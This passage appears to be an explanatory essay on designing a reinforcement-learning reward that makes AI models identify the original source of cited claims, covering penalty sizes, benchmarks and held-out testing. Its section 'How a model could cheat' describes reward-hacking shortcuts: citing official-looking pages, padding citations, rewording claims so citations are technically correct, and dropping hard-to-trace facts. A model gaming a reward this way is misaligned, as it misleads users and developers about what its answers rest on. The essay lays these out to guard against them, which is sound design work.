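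Whoever designs the training also has to set the penalty for a wrong label. Suppose the model must say whether each page it cites is the origin. It earns 1 point for correctly calling a page the origin, loses k points for doing so incorrectly, and earns 0.4 points for saying that it couldn't establish the origin. If the model is right with probability p, claiming that a page is the origin earns p − k(1 − p) points on average, so it should make the claim only if this is more than 0.4.

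| Penalty for a false "origin" label (k) | Confidence at which claiming "origin" pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 80% |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, the model does best by naming a page as the origin even when it is probably wrong. If the penalty is very large, the model would rarely name one. The right size depends on the use. A journalist checking a quotation may want a best guess, while someone reading about a medical treatment may be better served if the model admits it is unsure.

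*GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for naming the source sentence behind each sentence of its answer and for stating whether it quoted, compressed or drew an inference from that source. A model that finds the right sentence but gives the wrong relation gets no reward for that link. An origin reward could likewise give no credit when a model finds the right source but mislabels it as "copy" or "origin". The inference label could also flag steps like the one from "need repair" to "unsafe", although it was the hardest of the three for models.

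When an assistant divides the work between models, each model has to pass the label on with the claim, because *LaunderBench* found that ordinary summaries often omit it.

The test questions should come from subjects, publishers and patterns of copying that weren't in the training data. Otherwise, the model could do well by memorising which websites usually publish first. An origin reward should be tested on both new kinds of source, as Schuster and colleagues did, and a new field, as Choi and colleagues did. Like *LaunderBench*, the test should also include claims that do have independent support.

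Developers could test the reward before spending money on training. Zhu and colleagues tested their rubrics by changing three to five facts in each of 750 reports and measuring how often the rubric scored the accurate version higher. Rubrics built from evidence did so 93.9% of the time, compared with 86.8% for ordinary ones. To test an origin reward, developers could take a good answer, replace the citation of the agency's report with a citation of an accurate rewrite, and see whether the score falls, which it wouldn't under DR Tulu's citation rules.

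### How a model could cheat

Models trained by reinforcement learning often find ways to raise the score without doing what the developers wanted, and an origin reward offers several.

The easiest shortcut for a model would be to cite whatever looks official. If most origins in the training set are government reports, the model can learn to pick government addresses without tracing anything. If a local reporter discovered that inspectors had skipped the busiest road, the model would then cite the agency instead of the reporter. Training examples in which an official page repeats a newspaper's finding would make this shortcut less effective.

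A model could also cite the agency's report without using it, or cite so many pages that the origin is probably among them. Checking that each page supports its claim deals with the first problem. For the second, penalizing wrong citations works better than a cap like CaRR's, which still allows 20 guesses.

Rewording the claim is harder to prevent. The claim "Twelve percent of bridges are unsafe" has no origin, but a model could reword it as "A news site reported that twelve percent of bridges are unsafe" and cite the news site's own page. It could do this with every doubtful claim, and each citation would be technically correct. This rewording is sometimes what the historians recommended. But when the user asked about the bridges, describing only the coverage doesn't answer the question, so the reward has to include whether the model answered it.

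A model may also leave out claims that are difficult to trace, because a claim that isn't in the answer can't have a bad citation. Official figures are usually easier to trace than a reporter's interviews, so the answers could slowly lose the original reporting that the reward was meant to favour. A rubric that lists the facts a good answer must contain would help, provided that whoever writes it knows the facts a model might omit.

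Publishers would also respond if assistants began to prefer original sources. A site that rewrites wire stories, for example, could backdate its pages, remove its credit lines and describe its articles as exclusive. A model that had learned from older pages to trust those signals would be easy to fool, and a test on the same older pages wouldn't reveal the problem. Developers would have to keep collecting new examples, including pages from sites that are trying to pass as the source.
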